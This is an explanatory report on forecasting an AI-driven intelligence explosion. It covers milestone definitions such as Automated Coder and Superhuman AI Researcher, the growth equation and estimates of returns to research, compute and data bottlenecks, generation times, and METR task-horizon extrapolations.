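# Forecasting when an intelligence explosion will happen, and how government-enforced slowdowns enter the forecasts

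## What an intelligence explosion is, and which milestones get dated

An intelligence explosion is an acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of advances into months or less. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good, a British mathematician, concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind (quoted in Gizmodo).

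The argument does not establish how long each round of design takes or whether each improvement is harder to find than the last. Much of the current disagreement is about these two questions.

Current forecasts start from a less capable machine than Good's, because AI that is good at AI research can speed up AI progress without surpassing people at everything. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines the explosion as "a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress" in which advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. The paper, whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, contrasts this with the fast but fairly steady progress of the last few years. At ten times today's pace, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks.

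AI could drive the acceleration through hardware, by helping to design and make more and better chips, or through software, by improving algorithms, training data, code and the way a lab runs its research. In a software-driven intelligence explosion, all the gains come from software while the stock of chips stays roughly constant. Chan and colleagues concentrate on this route because AI systems are improving rapidly at the kind of research that yields software advances, and because those advances feed back quickly. A company can use an improved model in its own research almost at once, whereas a better chip usually requires years of manufacturing and construction first. In the loop the paper describes, better AI acts as a larger and faster research workforce, which then builds better AI. Whether the loop speeds up or dies out depends largely on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.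 Chan and colleagues add that AI-driven hardware improvements would make an explosion even more likely.

### Why forecasters date milestones

Nobody can say exactly when an intelligence explosion starts, because companies hand research over to AI task by task and progress speeds up gradually. Chan and colleagues want governments to be able to detect the onset, but they concede that defining an intelligence explosion precisely is tricky and leave that to future work. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) similarly says in *Quickly, There's No Time* that recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI) does not begin at one fixed time. He thinks it is still useful to speak of a point at which it has clearly begun in earnest.

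The word "timeline", which forecasters use for an estimate of when something in AI will happen, is similarly vague. Mowshowitz lists six things that people date with it, including the arrival of a system with particular capabilities, the first effects on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. So forecasters pick milestones and try to define them precisely enough that two people could agree on whether one had been reached.

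Many of the definitions in the 2026 debate come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). The scenario describes the rise of superhuman AI at a fictional company, OpenBrain, and has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which developers slow down. AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, according to the later summary in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026).

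The group has since mostly dropped the term "artificial general intelligence" because people define it so differently. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses a 2023 survey of AI academics to show how much a definition can change a forecast. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of every human occupation, though one might expect the two dates to be close.

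The group forecasts a sequence of milestones instead of using the general term. Each milestone has a short definition and a more exact test based on imagining the AI placed in the present day.

| Milestone | In short | Test in the AI Futures Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated Coder (AC) | The leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Working alone on 5% of the company's computing power, the AI is as productive as the company's human coders would be without AI |
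| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Roughly, a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI | On 1% of the company's computing power, the AI matches the research taste of a staff in which everyone is as skilled as the top researcher; it also passes the AC test |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large tech company's resources and three months to prepare, the AI could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the US |
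| Superintelligence (ASI) | Much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Same conditions and same share of jobs, but the AI is twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional |

"Research taste" in the second test is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. An AC only has to implement experiments, while a SAR also has to decide which ones are worth running. Both tests compare AI without people to people without AI, though a real company would use both. An AC could therefore exist while every engineer still has a job, as long as the company would rather lose the engineers than the AI.

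The TED-AI test covers 95% of remote jobs, but to allow for a shortage of chips, it only requires a system to be able to do any tenth of them at once, using half of the country's AI computing power. Because the test covers only remote work, a system could pass without being able to do physical jobs such as plumbing. The test also concerns what the AI could do after three months of preparation, so a company could have a TED-AI in its data centers well before employment statistics showed any effect.

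Superintelligence is the hardest of the four milestones to define precisely, because its definition requires one gap to be twice another, and measuring the gaps requires a unit. The AI Futures Project uses standard deviations, the usual measure of spread in a population, to define a related milestone, an AI that is superintelligent only at AI research. If a company's best researcher is three standard deviations above its median researcher, the AI must be nine above the median, or six above the best researcher. No human population is large enough to contain anyone at that level. Although this definition is exact, applying it would take considerable judgment.

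The milestones are defined separately because a system could reach some without reaching others. For example, a system could run a lab's research better than the world's best team would, writing all the code, picking the right experiments and drawing the right lessons from them. The same system could be no better than a competent junior at patent law or drug chemistry because it has had little data from those fields to learn from. It would be an AC and a SAR, but not a TED-AI.

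Forecasters disagree about how long the step from SAR to TED-AI would take. Mowshowitz expects it to be quick, because a company would use its SAR to build something better. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a more skeptical view. People with long timelines often hold that the step depends on things outside the lab, such as collecting data in other fields, and that evidence of AI speeding up AI research does not bear on this. Tadepalli finds this plausible but does not claim to have settled it. The AI Futures Project describes its own conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough. A date for SAR is therefore better supported than a date for TED-AI, even when both come from the same model.

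The AI Futures Project defines SAR, TED-AI and superintelligence as three different milestones, but some writers don't keep them separate. Tadepalli treats a forecast of TED-AI as a forecast of superintelligence, and Mowshowitz sometimes also uses "superintelligence" to mean a SAR. Anyone reading a predicted date for superintelligence should therefore check which milestone the forecaster meant.

### When takeoff starts and how long it lasts

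Takeoff is the period between the automation of AI research and superintelligence. When it starts and how fast it goes are separate questions, and forecasters often answer them with separate tools. METR, a research organization that measures the capabilities and risks of AI agents, has published a model that addresses only when takeoff starts. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats coding and research taste as a single skill. It can estimate the time to an AC or a SAR, but not how a SAR's superhuman taste would then change the pace of research. Forethought, another research organization, is better known for work on takeoff speed. Its researcher Tom Davidson models how fast and how large a software-driven explosion would be.

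A late start is compatible with a fast takeoff. In a December 2025 forecast that is now out of date, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave even odds of an AC by mid-2032, a fairly distant date by the group's standards. Yet Lifland put a 30% chance on superintelligence arriving within a year of the AC, and 60% within three years. An early start can also be followed by a slow takeoff. In some of the group's simulations, AI research becomes fully automated but the explosion then dies down, and superintelligence arrives only once more chips are available.

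In the AI Futures Model, simulations with an early start also tend to have a fast takeoff, partly because some settings strengthen the effect of automation both before and after the milestone. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, was not sure that this is right, because if the start comes late, companies will have accumulated vast numbers of chips by then, which could make takeoff extremely fast.

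Some takeoff forecasts count from AC and others from SAR, which comes later, so their lengths can't be compared directly. A one-year takeoff counted from AC is faster than a one-year takeoff counted from SAR, because the year also includes the automation of research taste.

### Medians and likeliest years

A timeline is usually a probability distribution, in which the forecaster spreads 100% probability over the possible dates. Here is an invented example for some milestone.

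| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 25% | 45% |
| 2029 | 15% | 60% |
| 2030 | 10% | 70% |
| 2031–2040 | 15% | 85% |
| After 2040, or never | 15% | 100% |

The most likely single year, or mode, is 2028. The median, the date by which the running total reaches 50%, falls in 2029. The forecaster can therefore consistently say that 2028 is the most likely year and that the milestone will probably come after 2028. The distribution is right-skewed, meaning that its late side extends for decades, while its early side is short because the milestone cannot arrive in the past. The median doesn't depend on how far the late side extends, so moving the last 15% from the 2040s to the 2090s would leave it at 2029.

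Real forecasts have this shape. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's December 2025 distribution for the AC had its 10th percentile in mid-2027, its median in mid-2032 and its 90th percentile in 2085, so the 90th percentile was about ten times as far from the median as the 10th was. The AI Futures Project told a reader that one reason for the long tail is that it expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years, which spreads the late outcomes over more years.

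A distribution can also be conditional. The November 2026 forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) apply only if no substantial deliberate slowdown occurs.

### The measures behind the dates

Forecasters extrapolate from several quantities, two of which are easy to confuse. Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up people's work. With an uplift of 2x, a researcher finishes in one week what used to take two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, compares a 10x uplift to a researcher living through ten working days for every day that passes for everyone else. Cotra warns against picturing it as ten researchers in place of one, since a team of ten does not get ten times as much done per hour.

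AI-attributable acceleration is how many times faster overall AI progress runs because AI helps produce it. It excludes acceleration from other causes, such as a company buying more chips. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put Anthropic's progress at about twice its historical rate, and Lifland and colleagues worked out that AI accounted for a factor of about 1.7.

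A given acceleration requires a much larger uplift. The reason involves a third quantity, effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency gained from better software. If a company trains with ten times the computing power and uses methods that need only a third as much of it for the same result, its effective compute rises thirtyfold.

Suppose, for illustration, that software contributes 6 of every 10 units of yearly growth in effective compute and extra chips contribute the other 4 (measured on a logarithmic scale, so the contributions add up). To double overall growth to 20 units while the chips' contribution stays at 4, software's contribution has to rise to 16, or about 2.7 times its original level. Cotra's estimate is similar, at roughly 2.5 to 3 times.

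Researchers' labor is in turn only one input to software progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, if labor and experiments matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labor, so the required uplift is the square of the software speedup. To allow for uncertainty about how much of the speedup comes from AI, Cotra uses a range of 2x to 3x, which gives a required uplift of about 4x to 9x. If experiments matter more than labor, the required uplift is larger.

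Effective compute measures what goes into a model, adjusted for efficiency. To measure the resulting capabilities, many forecasters use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The index combines scores from 41 benchmarks, which are standardized tests for AI, into one number per model. Models eventually score close to the maximum on any single benchmark, which can then no longer tell them apart. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a statistical method similar to those examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. When several models have taken the same benchmarks, their scores show which benchmarks are harder. The method then places models and benchmarks on a common scale, where a model scores higher by doing well on harder benchmarks.

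*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, from Epoch AI, sets the index's scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and a medium setting of OpenAI's GPT-5 150. These units are arbitrary, but the slope matters for forecasting. Ho, Denain and colleagues list detecting sudden accelerations among the uses of their method, and METR's Anthropic assessment relies on the same idea, using the company's internal version of the index, AECI. If a company's models used to gain 15 points a year and now gain 30, progress on the index has doubled in speed. Concluding that AI progress in general has doubled in speed requires assuming that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down.

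## When automated research would speed itself up

An automated research workforce grows with every improvement in AI, but each improvement also uses up an idea, and the next idea is usually harder to find. Progress speeds up if the workforce grows fast enough to make up for this added difficulty, and slows down otherwise. Most quantitative work on intelligence explosions models these two effects with an equation from the economics of innovation, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995.

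### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues use this version in the supplement to their paper:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

- A is the quality of AI software. If this year's methods need a third of the computing power that last year's needed for the same result, A has tripled.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- E is effective research labor, the amount of research work that people and AI systems do.
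- λ (lambda) describes what extra researchers add. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1 they add less than that, because they partly duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, a workforce of constant size would improve software by the same percentage every year. The higher β is, the faster that percentage shrinks as software gets better.

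Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality, which is E^λ / A^β. More labor raises the growth rate, and better software lowers it because the easier ideas have already been found.

While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once research is fully automated, E depends on A. Suppose A measures how efficiently a model runs. Doubling that efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, so E = kA, where k is a constant. The growth rate then becomes c × A^(λ−β), where c = k^λ is also a constant. This rate rises as software improves only if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1.

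The returns to research effort, r, is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles once. If r is 1.4, doubling research effort yields 1.4 doublings of software quality and, under full automation, 1.4 doublings of the workforce, which is more than the next round requires. If r is 0.7, each round yields less than the next one requires. If r is exactly 1, software keeps improving at a constant rate.

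The step E = kA is less secure if A measures how cheaply companies can train a model of a given ability, because cheaper training makes a company's automated researchers smarter rather than more numerous. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective workforce still grows in proportion to A, but they call this assumption potentially questionable.

### Progress with r above and below 1

In their worked example, Chan and colleagues set λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency. The growth rate reaches ten times its original level after about 8.5 doublings. The paper rounds this up to nine, which take about 17 months in total.

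The table compares this case to one where r = 1 and to an invented one where λ = 0.7 and β = 1, so r = 0.7.

| | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 3rd doubling | 2.6 months | 4.5 months | 6.8 months |
| 6th doubling | 1.2 months | 4.5 months | 12.7 months |
| 9th doubling | 0.5 months | 4.5 months | 23.8 months |
| All nine | 17 months | 40.5 months | 107 months |

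In all three cases the software ends up 512 times better. With r at 0.7 this takes almost nine years, and by then the growth rate has fallen to about 15% of its original level. It keeps falling after that but never reaches zero.

The 17-month figure depends on more than r. If both exponents are half as large, r is still 1.39, but λ − β is only about 0.195, and progress takes about 32 months to become ten times faster. There is also reason to doubt the example's exponents. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Jones's model normally keeps λ at 1 or below to allow for duplicated work. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, regard values above 1 as unrealistic. They say the two exponents cannot be estimated separately from the data, though they hope the ratio can be. The threshold at r = 1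 is therefore better supported than any estimate of how quickly progress would speed up.

However, the example starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any jump when automated researchers first arrive. That jump could be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and that an AI system uses around 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's day of work. If expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems, that is enough for a workforce of 20 million, which they say could be off by a factor of ten either way. Even with r below 1, such a workforce could speed up progress for a while before diminishing returns slowed it again.

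### What the historical data say about r

Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could stop the loop: diminishing returns, limited computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and research steps that take a fixed amount of time. Only diminishing returns enter the equation directly.

Diminishing returns are well documented in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where it has taken more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. AI research has used up easy gains too. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, which a field can discover only once. But an explosion is still possible with diminishing returns, as long as r stays above 1.

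Ho and Whitfill estimated r by comparing the growth of research effort with the growth of software efficiency in three fields. They measured effort by the number of papers that appeared each year. They had only an average growth rate for efficiency in each field, so they used Bayesian inference, which starts from a broad range of possible values and gives more weight to those that fit the data. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models is 1.89, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21, and the estimate for computer vision is 1.26, with an interval of 0.73 to 2.09. The interval for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) is 0.38 to 2.71. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning include values below 1, at which progress would fade.

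Other estimates also fall on both sides of 1. Tadepalli's comparison includes a range of 1 to 4 from a 2025 analysis by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, and an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess.

The true value could be lower than Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, partly because the stock of chips grew rapidly over the period they studied and some software improvements pay off only with more chips. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, for example, brings large gains when companies train with a lot of computing power and fairly small ones when they train with little. Some of what looks like a return to research may therefore be a return to having more chips, and the stock of chips would not grow much in a software-driven explosion.

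Other errors make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, such as better tools. Counts of language-model papers also miss ideas from neighboring fields, and counts of AI companies' staff and chips miss academic research. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies, so including it would lower the growth of inputs and raise r. Making researchers smarter may also help more than adding researchers, since many mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. But according to Ho and Whitfill, if output is defined as intelligence instead of efficiency, it has plausibly grown more slowly, which would lower r.

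The choice of input measure alone can move r across the threshold. In a second calculation, Ho and Whitfill measured research input by OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025 instead of by paper counts. On a logarithmic scale, where 0.69 a year is a doubling, staff grew by 0.85 a year, computing power by 1.3 and software efficiency by 1.1. They gave computing power two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending. Combined inputs grew by about 1.15 a year, slightly faster than software efficiency, so r comes out at about 0.96, half the estimate from paper counts.

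Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, examined how this uncertainty affects the date. They replaced the smooth growth curve with separate improvements that arrive at random times. An explosion still happens if and only if r is above 1, but its timing varies even when r is known exactly. With Chan and colleagues' exponents and improvements that each double A, the model's equation reaches infinity after 19 months on average, with a 90% range of roughly 10 to 32 months. Many small improvements would average out and give a narrower range.

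Uncertainty about r extends the range of possible timelines more on the slow side than on the fast side. Li and colleagues also tried a distribution for r that matches the computer vision interval, which gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median time to the explosion is about 17 months, but there is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years, because r could be only slightly above 1. They present these numbers as illustrations, not as forecasts of AI development.

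### Chips and data for experiments

The growth equation has no term for the chips researchers use to test their ideas, and a software-driven explosion would multiply the workforce without adding chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, accounts for this limit by simulating progress with a fixed amount of computing power for experiments. According to Tadepalli's comparison, the paper's central value for r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

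Ho and Whitfill show how much the correction could lower r. If computing power has two thirds of the weight in research, progress depends on the cube root of labor (Cotra's simple model, with equal weights, used the square root). Automation then increases only the part of research input that comes from labor, and r falls to a third of its estimated value. For language models it falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates fall below 1. The corrected r would be above 1 only if the original were above 3, which is near the top of the interval for language models.

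This calculation assumes that extra labor always helps at least a little. The limit is stricter if labor and computing power are complements, meaning that more of one helps little without more of the other. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a standard formula in which the parameter ρ (rho) measures how well labor and computing power can replace each other. At ρ = −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster.

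The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ. With equal weights on labor and computing power, it is 2^(−1/ρ), which is 32 at ρ = −0.2, 4 at −0.5 and 2 at −1. At 30 times today's pace, a year of progress would take about 12 days, so a ceiling near 30 would still allow an intelligence explosion, while a ceiling of 2 would not. The article quotes an Epoch AI post that says no good estimate of ρ is known.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well labor can substitute for computing power in AI research in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025). Their answer depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If small experiments are good enough, the data suggest that labor can substitute for computing power. If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as frontier training runs, the limited data available suggest that labor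 and computing power are very strong complements and that a software-driven explosion is not possible.

In Whitfill and Wu's analysis, better algorithms don't remove the bottleneck by themselves. They reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments, but they also make frontier training more efficient in the same proportion, and the experiments have to keep up with it. A stronger argument against the bottleneck is that small experiments can be informative about large models. Researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs, and automated researchers might learn to do it better. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed.

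Ho and Whitfill would like to settle the question by experiment. For example, one test could give groups of researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and measure how much each group discovers. Another could check whether algorithms that work in small runs also work in large ones. The most informative version of the second test requires enough chips for a frontier training run, which few organizations have.

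Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In math, coding and much of AI research, models can generate their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. Biology depends more on slow and costly feedback from the physical world. A data shortage may therefore do more to delay the step from superhuman AI research to expertise in every field than to stop AI research from speeding up.

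### Tasks that stay with people

The equation with E = kA describes research that AI has taken over completely. If people still do a few of the tasks, those tasks can limit how fast research goes. Suppose AI does 90% of the work at unlimited speed, and every project needs all of its tasks in fixed proportions. The human researchers can all move to the remaining 10%, which makes research ten times faster, but adding more AI researchers won't make it any faster.

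The ceiling rises as AI takes over more tasks, so the speed of automation matters. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek modeled this in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), with AI improving both software and hardware. According to Chan and colleagues, the paper found that fast enough automation in both areas could in principle cause an intelligence explosion despite the bottlenecks. Nobody has good data on which tasks will stay difficult for AI.

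In a paper from October 2026, Tadepalli tries to measure whether automation outpaces these bottlenecks. He first objects to the standard equation because it assumes that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli avoids this by splitting AI progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

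An intelligence explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still require humans become the bottleneck. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks, and the number of automated researchers never grows. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and the lower one determines whether an explosion happens.

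For efficiency, Tadepalli divides growth in efficiency (0.92 a year on the logarithmic scale) by growth in research staff (0.86), which gives 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and the spread of task lengths in METR's test suite implies that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. After removing the part of this trend that comes from extra computing power, Tadepalli gets 3.45 for capability, well above the threshold.

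In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, both conditions held 49% of the time. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on how wide the ranges are. The more informative result is that efficiency growth matters most, accounting for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. Estimates of that growth run from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

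The model has no term for experiments, which may be the most serious bottleneck, so the 49% doesn't account for them. The model counts the possibility that AI develops much better research taste than any person only as a gain in efficiency, and it never reaches full automation. These last two limitations could make an explosion look less likely than it is.

A different model suggests that progress would come in bursts, without lasting acceleration, as long as automation is partial. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare research to picking apples, where each generation of AI can reach up to a certain height. A new AI system quickly picks the apples it can reach and then runs into diminishing returns, after which human work becomes worthwhile again.

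*An apple picking model for AI R and D*, a LessWrong post about the model, is pessimistic about the experiments that Ho and Whitfill want. Experiments run over the next year or two would probably test AI that cannot yet do the whole job, and such AI could show diminishing returns even if a fully automated system would not. Measurements of how much AI already speeds up work at AI companies have the same problem, so a modest speedup today is weak evidence against a large one after full automation.

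### Steps that take a fixed amount of time

Some research steps are slow no matter how many researchers there are. Frontier training runs can take three months or more. Companies can shorten the wait by improving an existing model after its main training run, or by finding methods that reach the same ability with less training. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much time either approach can save.

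The growth equation assumes that any improvement in A adds to the workforce at once. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) instead focuses on the generation time, which is the time it takes to go around the loop from one improvement to the next. If this time cannot fall below some minimum, only a limited number of rounds fit into a year. Each round adds a finite amount, so AI quality cannot become infinite by any particular date.

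Automated research could fit an unlimited number of rounds of improvement into a finite time only if the generation time, meaning the time each round takes, shrank toward zero fast enough. If rounds took 1 year, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, any number of them would finish within two years. But if they took 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time would grow without limit, because the rounds shrink too slowly. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero.

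An explosion could still happen even if there is a minimum generation time. Ord describes a plausible sequence in which AI shortens the loop from human to machine speed, raising the growth rate until the loop can't get any shorter. The growth rate then levels off at a high value. For example, if the shortest possible loop takes a month and each round improves AI by 30%, AI would become about 23 times better every year. Eventually it would approach some limit, and progress would slow down.

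If each round also brings a larger percentage gain than the last, growth keeps accelerating despite the delay. Li and colleagues considered a version of the equation in which improvements reach the workforce three months late. With r at 1.39, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, A could grow from 100 to 10,000 in 6.4 months, then to 100 million in the next 6.4.

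Ord's analysis also implies that growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third would be faster than exponential but would not show that progress was heading for infinity, or that the acceleration would last. Returns can change later, so measuring an r above 1 over some period is evidence for an explosion but cannot confirm one. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times.

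### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad draws on several of these frictions to argue against the claim that self-improving AI would get smarter at an accelerating rate until it was far more intelligent than people. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence. Ideas get harder to find, any one bottleneck can hold up the whole process, and physical limits eventually constrain growth. Thorstad argues that supporters have not shown that growth could continue for a long time despite these obstacles.

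Thorstad also points out that enormous increases in computing power have often brought only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess. Ord's work on measurement weakens this argument. Chess ratings are a logarithm of a player's strength, where strength determines the odds of winning. If a program's rating rises linearly, its odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore grow exponentially. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence, so linear gains on one of them don't show that returns to intelligence are low.

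The argument about the burden of proof is stronger. The estimates of r come from a period of limited automation, and an explosion would involve far more automation. But Thorstad argues against sustained growth, which Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion does not require. If AI research ran ten times faster for a year and then stalled, it would meet their definition, and Thorstad's argument would not rule it out.

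### Why infinity is not a forecast

In Chan and colleagues' example, the first nine doublings take 17.3 months without rounding. Each doubling is shorter than the last, and the infinitely many that remain fit into the next 1.7 months. Taken literally, the equation gives infinitely good software 19 months after full automation.

Chan and colleagues treat this as the point where the model breaks down, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. Ho and Whitfill similarly argue that an army of researchers like Alec Radford could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments to finish. Economists have tested the equation mostly on growth of a few percent a year, whereas in an explosion the workforce would grow many times over within a few years. Physical limits must eventually push r below 1,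 but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

People have taken such curves too literally before. Li and colleagues recount that in 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to two thousand years of population data. It implied that the population would become infinite on November 13, 2026. The curve fit a long period when more people meant faster growth, but that pattern ended when birth rates fell.

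Ord does not know whether anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. A model can describe much of the rise well and still fail before the end, just as exponential growth describes only the early spread of an epidemic. An intelligence explosion might also become dangerous well before the model fails, and Ord warns that even a tenfold speedup with no further acceleration could be dangerous.

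## Extrapolating the date of automated AI research

Early forecasts based the date of advanced AI on how much computing power it would take to train. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated that amount from comparisons with the human brain and projected when someone could afford it. Tom Davidson's 2023 model added a feedback loop, in which AI takes over more and more research tasks, bringing the date forward. Many current forecasts keep the feedback loop but start from measurements of what AI systems can already do.

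To turn such a measurement into a date, a forecaster needs its current value, its growth rate and a guess about the value at which the milestone arrives. If the measurement doubles at a steady pace, the time remaining is the number of doublings left multiplied by the doubling time. The AI Futures Project has tried this for its Automated Coder (AC) milestone, using the length of tasks AI can complete, coding uplift and the leading AI company's revenue.

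### Task length

The best-known trend comes from METR. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, then ran AI models on the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a curve relating the chance of success to how long a task takes people. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. The longest time horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

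A ten-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person ten hours, not to how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish such tasks much sooner. A company also can't hand over every shorter task, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, as one of the method's main authors pointed out in a January note for METR (2026).

The doubling time depends on which years go into the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision with more tasks, gives 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The table below extends each trend from Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts that model's horizon at about 12 hours.

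| Trend since | Doubling time | Horizon of a work month (167 hours) | Horizon of a work year (2,000 hours) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 196 days | Early 2028 | Early 2030 |
| 2023 | 131 days | Mid-2027 | Autumn 2028 |
| 2024 | 89 days | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |

The starting point is uncertain too. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of about 3.6 doublings, or almost 16 months if each doubling takes 131 days.

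Nobody knows what horizon an AC would have. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered the requirement from three years to one, measured at 80% reliability, because Opus 4.6 was so impressive. Lifland's figure in the original version of the model was 125 years. One year and 125 years are about seven doublings apart, which would take 28 months at Kokotajlo's doubling time of four months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an AC.

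METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long projects involve colleagues, a manager and a lot of background knowledge. A forecaster who thinks the tests overstate how well AI would do on such projects can allow for this by requiring a longer horizon. This is why the requirement can be as long as 125 years, even though no software project takes one person that long. According to the January note, METR's suite also has no tasks that involve going back and forth with a person. It is therefore undefined whether an AI with a three-year horizon could finish a three-year project alone or only with a manager's regular feedback.

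Better tools would lower the required horizon. METR ran most models with basic, general-purpose tools, and a reader suggested to the AI Futures Project that a model with purpose-built tools might do an AC's work at a shorter measured horizon. The project replied that METR has since tried other setups and become somewhat more confident in its results, but that lowering the required horizon a bit would be reasonable.

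The shape of the trend can matter more than the target. An AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. The AI Futures Project therefore expects the doublings to start speeding up at some point. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, ten doublings take 26 months, rather than 40 at a steady pace, and the horizon becomes infinite by month 40.

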